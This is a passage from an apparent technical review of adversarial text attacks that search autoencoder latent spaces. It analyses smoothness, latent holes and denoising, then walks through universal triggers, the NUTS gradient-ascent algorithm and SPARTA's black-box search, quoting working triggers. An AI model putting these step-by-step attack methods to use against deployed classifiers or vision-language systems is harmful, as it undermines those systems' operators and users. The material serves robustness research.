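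Each round of training first updates the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss, then the critic to widen the score gap between real and generated codes, and finally the encoder and generator to narrow that gap. For text, the critic gets five updates per round, and its weights are clipped to between −0.01 and 0.01.

The first and last steps train the encoder toward competing goals. Reconstruction needs codes that the decoder can distinguish, while training against the critic favours codes that a small network could have produced from 100 random numbers.

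To test whether this made the codes smoother, Zhao, Kim and colleagues took 250 sentences and compared the code of each with the codes of 100 sentences that differed from it by at most five word edits. The codes pointed in much more similar directions in ARAE than in a plain autoencoder. But the test included no unrelated sentences, so we can't tell whether their codes would have been any less similar.

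A second test is more convincing. They swapped words within a sentence, encoded the damaged version, and measured the negative log-probability that the decoder gave the undamaged original (lower is better):

| Swaps | ARAE | Plain autoencoder | Original's probability, ARAE ÷ plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.19 | 1.06 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 4.07 | 4.51 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5.39 | 6.61 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 6.86 | 9.14 | 9.8 |
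| 4 | 7.47 | 9.97 | 12.2 |

ARAE was worse at copying intact sentences but better at recovering damaged ones, although it had never trained on damaged text. The last column gives the difference between the two scores as a probability ratio. After four swaps the difference is 2.5, so the original was typically about 12 times as probable under ARAE (e^2.5 ≈ 12). ARAE restored "A woman sunglasses wearing" to "A woman wearing sunglasses", while the plain autoencoder wrote "A woman sunglasses wearing sunglasses". ARAE's repairs were not always faithful. It changed "Pets down the galloping street" to "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine", which is fluent but adds a ravine.

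### Why copying does not put similar sentences together

ARAE's objective doesn't take into account which sentences are similar. Shen and colleagues studied whether this matters in a closely related model, the adversarial autoencoder (AAE). The AAE has no separate generator, and its discriminator compares the codes directly with noise from a fixed Gaussian prior.

Their analysis rests on three assumptions. The encoder can send any sentence to any point. The discriminator has done its job, so the codes of the n training sentences look like n random draws from the Gaussian. And the decoder can represent any probabilities that don't change too fast from one code to another. For some constant L, every sentence x and any two codes must satisfy

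|log p(x | c₁) − log p(x | c₂)| ≤ L · ‖c₁ − c₂‖

This is a Lipschitz condition like the one on the Wasserstein critic, applied to the decoder's log-probabilities.

Once the points are fixed, the encoder only has to assign a sentence to each one. Shen and colleagues prove that every one-to-one pairing allows the same best reconstruction score. Starting with the best decoder for one pairing, we can swap the codes of "the food is great" and "where can I park?", along with the decoder's probabilities for those two sentences at every point in the space. The decoder now gives each point's new sentence the probability it gave the old one, so the total score is unchanged. The Lipschitz condition still holds because the points haven't moved and the swap only changes which sentence each probability belongs to. Repeated swaps can produce any other pairing, so the best score doesn't depend on where each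 sentence is placed.

Shen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a toy test. They drew five random sequences of 50 zeros and ones, and made 100 variants of each by flipping each digit with probability 0.2. Two variants of the same sequence differ in about 16 places on average, and variants of different sequences in about 25. An AAE with two-dimensional codes learned to reproduce all 500 sequences perfectly, and its discriminator could not distinguish the codes from Gaussian noise. Yet the five clusters were mixed together in the latent space, so a short step from one sequence could lead to a member of another cluster.

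Although the theorem shows that the objective scores all arrangements equally, training need not produce a random one. Shen and colleagues found that even an untrained encoder places similar sentences fairly close together, and they suspect that training for reconstruction alone preserves much of this order.

### Rebuilding damaged sentences

Their remedy is the denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE), which receives a sentence with random words missing and has to produce the complete original.

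An example with four sentences shows why this helps. Two are nearly identical sentences about food, and the other two are nearly identical sentences about parking. The four points available for encoding them also form two tight pairs. Suppose the damage turns each sentence into its partner half the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged. From the code of "the food is great", the decoder may then have to produce either that sentence or "the food was great", so it should give each a probability of one half. The same is true of the code of "the food was great". If the two food sentences occupy neighbouring points, the decoder has no difficulty, because it needs the same probabilities at both.

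If a food sentence is placed next to a parking sentence, the decoder has to produce the two food sentences at one point and the two parking sentences at a point almost on top of it. The Lipschitz condition rules out such a sudden change. If the points practically coincide, the decoder can do no better than give each of the four sentences a probability of a quarter. The probability of the correct sentence falls from about a half to about a quarter, so training favours keeping partners together.

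Shen and colleagues prove this for points that are close enough within pairs and far enough apart between them. If the pairs are more than ζ apart, with L · ζ greater than about 0.88, it is sufficient that the distance within each pair is less than

(2 log σ(L · ζ) + log 2) / L, where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

For L = 10 and ζ = 1, this comes to 0.069.

For n sentences in clusters of size K, where damage can turn a sentence into any member of its cluster, they prove a ceiling on the average score:

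best score ≤ (1/n²) · Σ log σ(L · distance between codes) − log K

The sum runs over pairs of sentences from different clusters. A pair at the same point contributes log ½, or −0.69. With L = 10, moving their codes 0.26 apart changes the contribution to −0.07. Mixing clusters therefore lowers the upper bound. The result doesn't guarantee that training will find a well-separated arrangement, and Shen and colleagues call for further analysis of how the starting point and the learning process affect the outcome.

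In the toy test, the DAAE used the same architecture with random flips added to the input. It kept the five clusters apart and still reproduced every undamaged sequence.

For real text, they used short Yelp reviews and deleted each word with probability 0.3. They then checked how many of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours by word edits were also among its nearest neighbours in the latent space. The DAAE preserved 1.5 to 2 times as many as the AAE. Near "my waitress katie was fantastic, attentive and personable", the DAAE placed sentences about attentive managers and servers. The AAE's five nearest sentences included "the crab po boy was also bland and forgettable".

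ARAE preserved less than 1% of neighbours in this test. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that similar sentences have similar codes in ARAE, but the two results can both be true. If nearly all of a model's codes point in similar directions, neighbours will score high on similarity and still be hard to distinguish from other sentences. A good score on one smoothness test therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The low result is a concern for the inverter search, which used a version of ARAE, but it doesn't apply to it directly because that search used a different encoder and corpus and moved through noise vectors instead of codes.

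### How much can a short step change?

The Lipschitz condition makes it possible to put numbers on a short step. Against TreeLSTM, the most accurate of their three entailment classifiers, Zhao, Dua and Singh found adversaries at an average distance of 0.26. Taking L = 10 for illustration, the log-probability of any sentence can change over that distance by at most

10 × 0.26 = 2.6, and e^2.6 ≈ 13

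So a sentence's probability can rise or fall by a factor of at most about 13. An original sentence with a probability of 50% stays at or above 3.7%, and a rival that starts at 3% can reach at most 40%.

By these numbers, one sentence's probability can fall by a factor of 13 while another's rises by the same factor, so a sentence might overtake the original if it starts with at least 1/181 of the original's probability (e^5.2 ≈ 181). Less likely sentences cannot overtake it. If the decoder writes its most probable sentence, a step of this length can therefore only produce text that was already reasonably likely at the starting point. Whether that text resembles the original depends on how training has arranged the sentences in the latent space. The AAE, with its scrambled clusters, can satisfy the Lipschitz condition just as well as the DAAE.

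The calculation is only an illustration. The 0.26 is a distance between noise vectors, so L would have to cover the generator as well as the decoder. Shen and colleagues assume that some L exists but don't estimate it, and 10 may be far too low for a good language model. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, with a guaranteed limit on their sensitivity. A model with a limit below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary one. The model that matched the ordinary one's accuracy had a guaranteed limit of 10^264.

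That number is a worst case that combines the worst cases of all the layers, and Newhouse and colleagues found signs that the model operates far from it. They also measure distance differently, so their limits don't apply to ARAE or the DAAE. But their results suggest that a strong decoder may have no useful guarantee of smoothness, in which case an attacker has to measure smoothness by decoding nearby points and reading the results.

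### What longer steps do to a sentence

Shen and colleagues took such a measurement while trying to change the sentiment of reviews. They averaged the codes of positive and negative sentences, took the difference as a "sentiment vector" v, and added or subtracted multiples of it. A classifier judged whether the sentiment had changed, BLEU measured the overlap with the source sentence, and perplexity measured fluency:

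| Model | Step | Sentiment changed | Overlap with source (BLEU) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | v | 7.2% | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| AAE | 1.5v | 25.1% | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| AAE | 2v | 57.5% | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| DAAE | v | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| DAAE | 1.5v | 73.6% | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| DAAE | 2v | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |

In both models, longer steps changed the sentiment more often, kept less of the source sentence and made the text less predictable. The AAE lost much more fluency than the DAAE. Doubling the step roughly quadrupled the AAE's perplexity but raised the DAAE's by only about half. Given "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy", the AAE left the sentence unchanged until the step reached 2v, then wrote "the food is entirely and beef". The DAAE wrote "the food is tremendous and fresh" with the shortest step and "the food is gigantic" with the longest.

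Each model has its own v, so the same multiple of v is a different distance in each model. Comparing rows with similar amounts of change is fairer. The AAE at 2v changed the sentiment of 57.5% of sentences at a perplexity of 139.8, while the DAAE at 1.5v changed 73.6% at a perplexity of 54.1. The DAAE's smoother space kept the sentences readable, but they preserved somewhat less of the source, with a BLEU score of 18.2 against 27.4 for the AAE.

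Shen and colleagues wanted to change the sentiment of the text, but an attack on a sentiment classifier fails if the sentiment changes, because the correct label changes too.

### Why a short step can still reverse the label

With a step of just one v, the DAAE added "never" before "come back" in "i really love the authentic food and will come back again", a tiny change by any count of shared words. Similarly, "i can do it" is next to "i ca n't do it" on one path through the latent space of Bowman and colleagues' VAE.

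Denoising training encourages such neighbours. Suppose that "i will come back" and "i will never come back" are equally common in the training data, and that the damage deletes each word with probability 0.3. The first sentence stays intact with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. The second loses only "never" with probability 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or 7%, which makes it identical to the first. An ideal decoder that receives "i will come back" should therefore give the negated sentence 0.3 times the probability of the plain one. With L = 10, the Lipschitz condition allows the negated sentence to become as probable as the plain one within a distance of 0.06, less than a quarter of the average step against TreeLSTM.

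The underlying problem is that these models learn similarity from the form of sentences. The DAAE groups sentences that share words. According to Bowman and colleagues, the VAE's codes mostly capture the number of words and their parts of speech, with some information about topic. They note that sentences with opposite sentiment, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", can have similar codes. The same happens with single words. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are often close.

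The opposite error is also possible. Most readers would give "The film bored me" and "I nearly fell asleep in the cinema" the same label, but the two sentences share few words and may lie far apart in the latent space. A search that stays close to one could miss the other, even if the other would be a valid adversary.

A smooth space makes the search more efficient because candidates near the starting point are mostly readable and related to the original. Their labels still need a separate check, since a nearby candidate can have a different correct label. If adding "never" reverses a sentence's sentiment, a competent classifier will change its answer, much as a person would. A search that tests only whether the answer changed will return that sentence as an adversarial example, even though the classifier is right.

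## How smooth are text latent spaces in practice?

Researchers usually measure smoothness in one of two ways. In a noise test, they add Gaussian noise to the code of a real text, decode the result, and compare it with the text that the clean code gives:

c′ = c + σε, where ε ~ N(0, I)

Here σ sets the size of the noise in each coordinate. In an interpolation test, they decode points on the straight line between the codes of two texts and measure the perplexity of what comes out:

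c(α) = (1 − α)·c₁ + α·c₂, for α from 0 to 1

A noise test measures how far a typical random step can go before the text changes, but gives little information about what the text changes into. Text that is 90% similar to the original gets the same score whether the other 10% is synonyms or gibberish. A collapsed VAE would get a perfect score, because its decoder outputs the same sentence for every code.

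The interpolation test evaluates new text, but only for fluency, so a path through fluent sentences on unrelated subjects scores well. It also samples a different region from an attack, since the midpoint between two random texts is far from both and an attacker wants to stay near one. Because the results are averages, a short stretch of nonsense on a few paths barely changes them.

### Holes in early text VAEs

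A VAE's decoder is trained only on codes its encoder produces for training sentences. Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, suspected that editing a code often moves it to a region where the encoder's codes are rare. They trained a VAE with 80 numbers per code on restaurant reviews and found one number that predicted sentiment with about 75% accuracy. They then changed that number and decoded the edited code.

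One review complained that a pizza came without toppings and lacked flavour. Moving one number in its latent code by one standard deviation kept the complaint but added "pittsburgh sauce". Moving it to the most extreme value in the training data turned the review into praise for "the service" and for food that was "top notch in charlotte", with no mention of pizza. Across 1,000 test sentences, larger moves put the codes in sparser regions. Xu and colleagues also mapped the densely populated part of the space. This part was one connected piece in a VAE trained on images but many separate pieces in one trained on text.

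Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, looked for sudden jumps instead. They moved through the latent space in tiny steps and computed a ratio at each one:

distance between the decoder's outputs / distance between the codes

A point counts as a hole if its ratio is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile, the standard rule for outliers. They tested five VAEs on four datasets and collected 10,000 holes for each combination of VAE and dataset. In one run, they found 200 holes along only 85 lines while searching a cube with sides of about 0.1 in a latent space more than 5 wide.

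A hole and the point right beside it decoded to unrelated sentences, such as "the bridge was an old gentleman" and "a married couple is resting". Yet average perplexity was only 1% to 15% higher in the holes than beside them, so a test of fluency alone could easily miss this problem.

The outlier rule compares each jump with the same model's other jumps, so it will find some holes in almost any space. The count shows that text changes unevenly but doesn't measure what share of the space is unusable.

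Li and colleagues also argue that holes are not really vacant, because text decoded from them is far better than text from an untrained decoder. An untrained decoder is easy to beat, and the result doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, who call a region vacant when few training codes fall there and accept that the decoder may still work there.

### Why near-perfect copying can be brittle

Newer autoencoders copy text much more accurately than these VAEs, but their codes can still be very fragile. CALM, the system in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), packs every four tokens into one vector so that a language model can predict a vector at a time. Ten numbers per vector were enough to recover over 99.9% of the tokens. However, the researchers found it practically impossible to train a good language model on these vectors, because a small error in a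 predicted vector could decode to completely unrelated tokens.

A code that stores four tokens in ten numbers can be tightly packed. With a vocabulary of 32,768, each token carries up to 15 bits, so four carry up to 60. Each of the ten numbers would then have to hold 6 bits, or 64 distinguishable levels. Real text needs fewer bits because it uses only a small part of the possible token combinations. Still, training for reconstruction alone does not reward the encoder for leaving room between levels.

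Shao and colleagues made four changes:

- They switched to variational training, with a weight of only 0.001 on the KL penalty.
- They put a floor of 0.5 under each coordinate's penalty. Below the floor the encoder gains nothing by making a coordinate less informative, which guards against posterior collapse.
- During training, they randomly dropped 15% of the vector's numbers and masked 15% of the input tokens.
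- They enlarged the vector from 10 numbers to 128, which brings the load down to less than half a bit per number and leaves space for redundancy.

CALM's encoder learned distributions with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in each coordinate, and the decoder still recovered more than 99.9% of tokens from random draws. That accuracy is impressive, though the decoder had trained on exactly this kind of noise. CALM would also be awkward for attacking sentences because it decodes each group of four tokens independently. Moving one vector replaces a fragment without any check that the new one fits the words on either side.

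*Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling* (Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues, 2025) presents Cosmos, a system that provides codes for a diffusion model, which generates text by starting from noise and removing it step by step. An autoencoder trained only to reproduce tokens compressed 512 of them into 16 vectors and reconstructed them with 100% accuracy, but diffusion models did poorly in latent spaces trained this way.

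Cosmos therefore damages its data during training, much like the denoising autoencoder of Shen and colleagues, but it damages vectors instead of words. The encoder starts from the vectors that BERT computes for each token. Half the time, training blanks out 30% of these vectors, and the other half it mixes them with noise in roughly equal parts. The autoencoder must restore the undamaged vectors. Training also zeroes some of the numbers in the code so that the encoder spreads information across it.

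With these changes, the decoder reproduced texts almost perfectly under noise of σ = 1. In an interpolation test on 1,000 pairs of texts, perplexity rose towards the middle of the path for Cosmos, and rose much faster for the version trained only on tokens. However, this test adds noise to each point and passes it through the diffusion model before decoding. The diffusion model may correct bad points, which would not happen if an attacker decoded them directly.

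### Training the space and the generator together

A later system, LDLM, trains the encoder, decoder and diffusion model jointly. In *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026) ran the interpolation test without the repair step. They took 100 random pairs of 128-token texts and decoded 101 evenly spaced points on the path between each pair, which gave 10,100 texts for each of four latent spaces.

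All four spaces gave good text at the ends and worse text in the middle. LDLM's was the smoothest. Its peak perplexity was about a third of that of an autoencoder whose encoder never received a training signal from the diffusion model. The two systems share the same design and training noise, so the signal is the likely cause.

They also varied the noise added to the decoder's input during training and then measured the quality of newly generated text. Mauve scores how closely a set of generated texts resembles real text, with 100 for a perfect match, and entropy falls when a text repeats itself:

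| Training noise σ | Perplexity | Mauve | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 702.2 | 0.6 | 3.58 |
| 0.5 | 288.9 | 3.3 | 4.23 |
| 1.0 | 98.5 | 81.7 | 4.23 |
| 2.0 | 74.2 | 87.3 | 4.24 |
| 3.0 | 66.3 | 89.1 | 4.25 |
| 4.0 | 38.1 | 0.4 | 2.19 |
| Real text | 25.7 | 100 | 4.27 |

More noise helped up to σ = 3, but at σ = 4 the system collapsed into repetitive text. The collapsed system has the best perplexity of all six because such text is easy to predict. Measuring smoothness by perplexity alone, as the interpolation test does, could therefore make a collapsed system look smooth.

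### How much noise is a lot?

Pathak and colleagues have an autoencoder that reproduces long documents almost word for word, and they tested how well several versions of it tolerate noise in their codes. The table shows how similar the words decoded from noisy codes are to those decoded from clean codes. The second column is the standard deviation of the numbers in each version's codes. Qwen and Gemma are the small language models on which the versions are built. The "smoothed" versions have a KL penalty and an extra layer that rescales the code.

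| Version | Spread of the code | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reconstruction only | 2.21 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen, smoothed | 0.97 | 99.9% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemma, smoothed | 5.08 | 99.5% | 94.3% | 57.3% |

When noise is measured relative to the spread of the code, the smoothed Qwen version is slightly more robust than the first version. Noise of about one standard deviation corresponds to σ = 1 for the smoothed version, which scores 99.9%, and to σ = 2 for the first, which scores 97.3%. The smoothed version seems much more fragile when both are tested at σ = 2, but smoothing also shrank the code, so the same noise is relatively larger. Pathak and colleagues warn against comparing versions whose codes differ in scale. Dividing by the spread is still a rough correction for Gemma, where a few coordinates are far larger than the rest and inflate the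 spread.

They also decoded midpoints between pairs of texts. The results were often locally coherent but rarely a sensible average of the two meanings. A midpoint typically kept the sentence structure of one or both texts and swapped the people, actions or causes, and any such swap can change the correct label.

### SONAR

Most of these systems were built to generate text. SONAR, a multilingual sentence autoencoder, comes from translation, and Zinkovich and colleagues use it to search for adversarial paraphrases. Its encoder and decoder start out as the two halves of a translation model, with 24 layers each, and a single vector carries the sentence from one to the other. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

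translation + α · (distance between the codes of a sentence and its translation) + β · denoising

The first two losses are a promising way to group sentences by meaning. The autoencoders of the previous section group sentences that share words, but an English sentence and its Chinese translation share hardly any, so an encoder that places them together must rely on something other than shared words. Placing translations together doesn't guarantee that sentences with different meanings stay far apart.

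*SONAR* (2023) reports that adding the denoising loss improved reconstruction by more than 3.8 BLEU points but made the encoder slightly worse at matching sentences with their translations. The loss's weight, β, is therefore only 0.01. The paper also reports that fine-tuning the decoder on points between the code of a sentence and the code of its translation improved reconstruction by another 9.3 points without changing the codes. This fine-tuning also trains the decoder on points that no sentence occupies, although only on paths where the meaning should stay the same.

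An attacker can learn little about the decoder from matching scores. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which presents a successor to SONAR, reports that the error rate for matching Afrikaans sentences with English ones fell from 5.1% to 1.2%. That test uses only the encoder, so it doesn't measure how the decoder handles points between sentences.

Informal trials suggest that SONAR's decoded text starts to become garbled when the added noise is about half the length of the code vector, though this varies widely between texts. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026) found that certain coordinates of the code are sensitive to perturbation and can signal faulty decoding. They also detected these faults accurately by checking whether repeated encoding and decoding gave consistent results.

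An attacker could use that check by decoding a candidate, encoding the resulting sentence, and discarding the candidate if the new code is far from the original. This needs no queries to the target.

### Copying, compactness and smoothness

Latent search needs an autoencoder that is faithful, smooth and preferably compact, but Pathak and colleagues describe a basic tension among these properties. When they cut the Qwen version's code from 256 vectors to 64, the share of documents it copied word for word fell from 92.8% to zero. CALM needed almost thirteen times as many numbers per vector to make its code robust.

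Exact copying and smoothness can also conflict. In LDLM's tests, generated text had a perplexity of 156.3 when the encoder was trained to recover exact tokens, 98.5 when it was trained to recover a language model's internal vectors, and 124.8 when it was trained to do both. Meshchaninov and colleagues explain that the decoder receives noisy codes, so it can recover exact tokens only if the encoder places different texts far apart. With internal vectors, two texts with similar vectors can stay close together, because predicting the average of the two vectors is accurate enough for both.

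Smoothing a latent space does not always make copying less accurate. It raised the Qwen version's share of perfect copies from 92.8% to 97.4%. For Gemma, the KL penalty alone cut the share from 53.6% to 29.8%, but adding the extra layer raised it to 70.6%.

### Random noise is easier to survive than a search

These results show that careful training makes text latent spaces much more tolerant of random noise. But an attacker chooses where to move, or at least which results to keep.

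Random noise is even less likely to find the worst direction here than in the inverter's 100-number noise space. The Qwen version's code has 256 × 896 = 229,376 numbers, so noise with σ = 1 has a length of about √229,376 ≈ 479. Suppose the text changes at a flat boundary 4 units away. The noise's movement towards that boundary is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, whatever the size of the code, and exceeds 4 about once in 30,000 draws. The decoder would therefore pass nearly every noise test at a length of 479, yet its output would change after a step of 4 straight towards the boundary. Real boundaries aren't flat, but a decoder with a good noise score could still be vulnerable to short steps in particular directions. SONAR's sensitive coordinates hint at where a search might find them.

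Even a search that samples at random keeps only the points that change the target's answer. Suppose that 1% of the points near a sentence decode to garbled text, and that garbled text changes the answer half the time while fluent text changes it once in a thousand times. A search that sampled 100,000 points would then return 500 garbled successes and 99 fluent ones, so about five in six would be garbled. An interpolation test that correctly found 99% of the points fluent would be badly misleading about what the attack returns.

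## How can the search be steered toward stronger attacks?

The inverter search samples at random around its starting point and doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. A white-box attacker can do better by following the target's gradient through the latent space. A black-box attacker can score every attempt and then draw more samples near those that scored well.

Either kind of steering finds errors sooner, but the search can drift towards vectors that decode to nonsense unless it has an anchor, a rule that keeps it close to good text.

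### One phrase for every input

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that puts a short phrase, the trigger, in front of an unchanged input. The same trigger has to work on every input of a given class, such as all positive film reviews. The attacker needs the target model's parameters to find the trigger, but anyone can use it afterwards.

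Their search starts from a repeated word, such as "the the the", and replaces the words one at a time. At each position it looks for the word whose embedding e′ makes

(e′ − e) · ∇L

as small as possible. Here e is the current word's embedding and ∇L is the gradient of the loss for the answer the attacker wants. The product estimates how a swap would change the loss, which saves running the target on every word in the vocabulary. One result was "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Nothing in the objective rewards fluency, and Wallace and colleagues left grammatical triggers to future research.

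Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, took up the problem by having ARAE write the trigger. Their method, Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS), appeared at the NAACL conference in 2021. It has no original sentence to stay close to, so it needs no inverter:

1. Draw a noise vector z₀ from a standard Gaussian, and set z = z₀.
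2. Run z through the generator and decoder to get a trigger of three, five or eight words.
3. Put the trigger in front of a set of texts that share a correct label, and compute the target's loss on them.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to z, and move z in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If z is now more than 10 away from z₀, pull it straight back until the distance is 10.
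6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until z has taken 1,000 steps.
7. Do all this from 256 different starting vectors, and choose among the resulting triggers by the target's accuracy and the trigger's fluency.

Steps 4 and 5 together are projected gradient ascent:

z ← Π[ z + 1,000 · ∇L ]

where Π is the pull back into the ball of radius 10 around z₀. The step size of 1,000 makes the ball matter, because a gradient only 0.01 long is enough to carry z from the centre to the edge.

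The gradient in step 4 has to pass through the decoder's choice of words, which normally blocks it. Song and colleagues get round this with a trick similar to the Gumbel-softmax, which gives every word i in the vocabulary a weight:

wᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Here pᵢ is the decoder's probability for the word, gᵢ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. The word with the largest weight is a random sample from the decoder's distribution, and the weights change smoothly with the probabilities. The target model therefore receives a real word, while the gradient passes back through the weights as if the target had received a weighted blend of words. The resulting gradient is approximate, but evidently accurate enough to guide the search.

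### How large is a ball of radius 10?

Song and colleagues keep the search within a ball of radius 10 around z₀ to avoid noise vectors unlike those the generator trained on. How well this works depends on the number of coordinates in z, which they do not give. The text generator in Zhao and colleagues' original ARAE paper takes noise vectors with 100 coordinates. If the pretrained version in NUTS does too, a typical noise vector has length √100 = 10, the same as the ball's radius.

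The ball is large enough for the search to rewrite the whole phrase. It extends from z₀ to the origin on one side and to vectors of length 20 on the other. Its radius is almost 40 times the average distance of 0.26 at which Zhao, Dua and Singh found adversaries against TreeLSTM.

The ball still excludes nearly all other typical noise vectors. Two random Gaussian vectors with 100 coordinates lie about √200 ≈ 14 apart, and only about one in two million lands within 10 of a given typical vector. The search can therefore move far from its starting point but can't reach most of the text the generator can produce, which is one reason to start from 256 different points.

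As a guard against strange vectors, though, the ball is rather loose. Nearly all Gaussian vectors of this size have lengths between 8 and 12, so the generator saw almost nothing else in training. Most directions are almost perpendicular to z₀, so a move of 10 typically ends at a length of

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14

which is well outside the usual range. A rule that also fixed the length of z would prevent this.

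Song and colleagues chose the radius by trying 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. A small radius gave weak attacks and a large one gave unnatural triggers, so their value of 10 is already a compromise between attack strength and text quality.

### Choosing among the candidates

The final choice uses a score in which lower is better:

score = target's accuracy + 0.05 × GPT-2 loss

The GPT-2 loss is the logarithm of the trigger's perplexity under the language model GPT-2. One unit of this loss counts as much as five percentage points of accuracy.

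For eight-word triggers against negative reviews, choosing by accuracy alone would have cut the target's accuracy to 7.68%, with a GPT-2 loss of 8.88. Choosing by the combined score gave 8.55% and a loss of 6.65. On these figures, the stronger trigger scores 0.077 + 0.444 = 0.521 and the more fluent one scores 0.086 + 0.333 = 0.418, and the lower score wins. Giving up less than one percentage point of attack strength lowered perplexity about ninefold (e^2.23 ≈ 9.3). The perplexity was still about 770, which is very high for English, although short phrases without context tend to have high perplexity.

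Reranking sacrificed little because strength and fluency were almost unrelated among the 256 candidates, with a correlation of −0.08 between accuracy and GPT-2 loss. Song and colleagues' conclusion that there is no inherent trade-off is too strong, because all 256 candidates came from the same generator and from balls of the same size, and widening the ball did make the triggers less natural.

### What the gradient bought

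The targets were an LSTM that classifies film reviews and an entailment classifier trained on SNLI. For entailment, the trigger goes in front of the hypothesis. Song and colleagues also tested a version without gradients, which takes the best of 256 random phrases from ARAE. The table gives the targets' accuracy on test data with eight-word triggers, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks:

| Inputs | No trigger | Best of 256 random ARAE phrases | NUTS | Wallace and colleagues' method |
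|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.00% | 43.23% | 26.95% | 15.51% |
| Negative reviews | 82.57% | 39.69% | 8.55% | 2.85% |
| Entailment | 89.76% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Neutral | 86.52% | 8.01% | 3.26% | 0.00% |
| Contradiction | 79.83% | 42.79% | 26.78% | 23.02% |

On negative reviews, the target's accuracy was 39.69% with random search and 8.55% with NUTS, which uses the gradient. Both searches produced 256 candidates, but NUTS used more computing because it took 1,000 steps to produce each one. A random search with 256,000 phrases to choose from would have done better than the one in the table.

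Wallace and colleagues' method was stronger still, cutting accuracy to 2.85% with the trigger "sunny vitality blessed lifetime lifetime counterparts without pitfalls". The NUTS trigger for the same reviews, "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", is closer to English, but "a" doesn't go with "children", and the phrase has no subject. Some shorter triggers are more natural. "They can deeply restore our" reads like the start of a real sentence, and it cut accuracy on negative reviews to 17.11%.

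Song and colleagues paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers one cent per judgement to assess whether texts seemed natural. The workers called 44.27% of the NUTS texts natural, compared with 22.84% of the baseline texts and 83.11% of real texts. NUTS therefore closed about a third of the gap between the baseline and real text.

The evidence from grammar checkers is much more limited. One checker reported errors in 9.38% of the words in the NUTS sentiment triggers and 15.63% of the words in the baseline's. Each method's six sentiment triggers contained 32 words in total, so these percentages correspond to three and five errors.

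### When the trigger changes the right answer

Many of the zeros in the entailment row, which look like the most impressive results in the table, probably don't reflect classifier mistakes. One five-word NUTS trigger for entailment was "a man stabbed his son". Suppose the premise is that two dogs are running through a field, and the hypothesis is that there are animals outdoors. With the trigger in front, the hypothesis also claims that a man stabbed his son, which the premise doesn't imply. A careful reader would stop answering "entailment", as the classifier did.

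This would explain why the best random phrase brought accuracy down to 0.03% without using a gradient, since almost any new claim is enough to break an entailment. Wallace and colleagues give another reason that may also apply. In their tests, the word "nobody" alone made one classifier label 99.43% of entailment examples as contradictions, and "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with that label in SNLI's hypotheses.

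The contradiction row is a fairer test. If a hypothesis contradicts the premise, adding another claim in front of it usually doesn't remove the contradiction, so the correct label should stay the same. On these examples, NUTS cut accuracy from 79.83% to 26.78%, nearly as far as the less natural baseline did.

For reviews, both methods ban a list of sentiment words from the trigger to keep it from changing the review's correct label. Without the ban, the search could add "amazing" to the front of a bad review. The list is crude, because a phrase can sound positive without using any word on it, but it blocks explicit sentiment words, which neither the ball nor GPT-2 can do.

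### Learning from scores alone

NUTS needs the target's gradient, so it doesn't work on a black box. SPARTA, a method by Zinkovich and colleagues, steers the search using only the target's outputs. It rewrites a query such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?" so that the target marks the wrong part of the picture. The search runs over the codes of the autoencoder SONAR, starting from the code c₀ of the original query.

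The quality of the target's answer is measured by its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct region. IoU is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a complete miss scores 0. SPARTA's reward for a rewritten query is the negative of the IoU.

Like a classifier's confidence score, the IoU can show progress before an attack succeeds. Suppose four rewrites give IoUs of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and a lower IoU earns a higher reward. Subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.73, −0.73, −0.24 and +1.70. The third rewrite did little damage, but the search can still use the small difference between it and the first two.

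SPARTA keeps a Gaussian cloud over the codes, with a centre μ that starts at c₀ and a separate spread for each coordinate. It then repeats the following 100 times:

1. Draw 32 codes from the cloud and decode each into a query.
2. Send the queries to the target along with the image, and compute the rewards.
3. Compare each reward with the prediction of a small value network, and standardise the differences as in the example. The results are the advantages.
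4. Adjust the centre and spread so that codes with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Decode the new centre and save the sentence.

Step 4 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much the search can gain from one batch of results. If ρ is the ratio of a code's new probability density to its old one, and A is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

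min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

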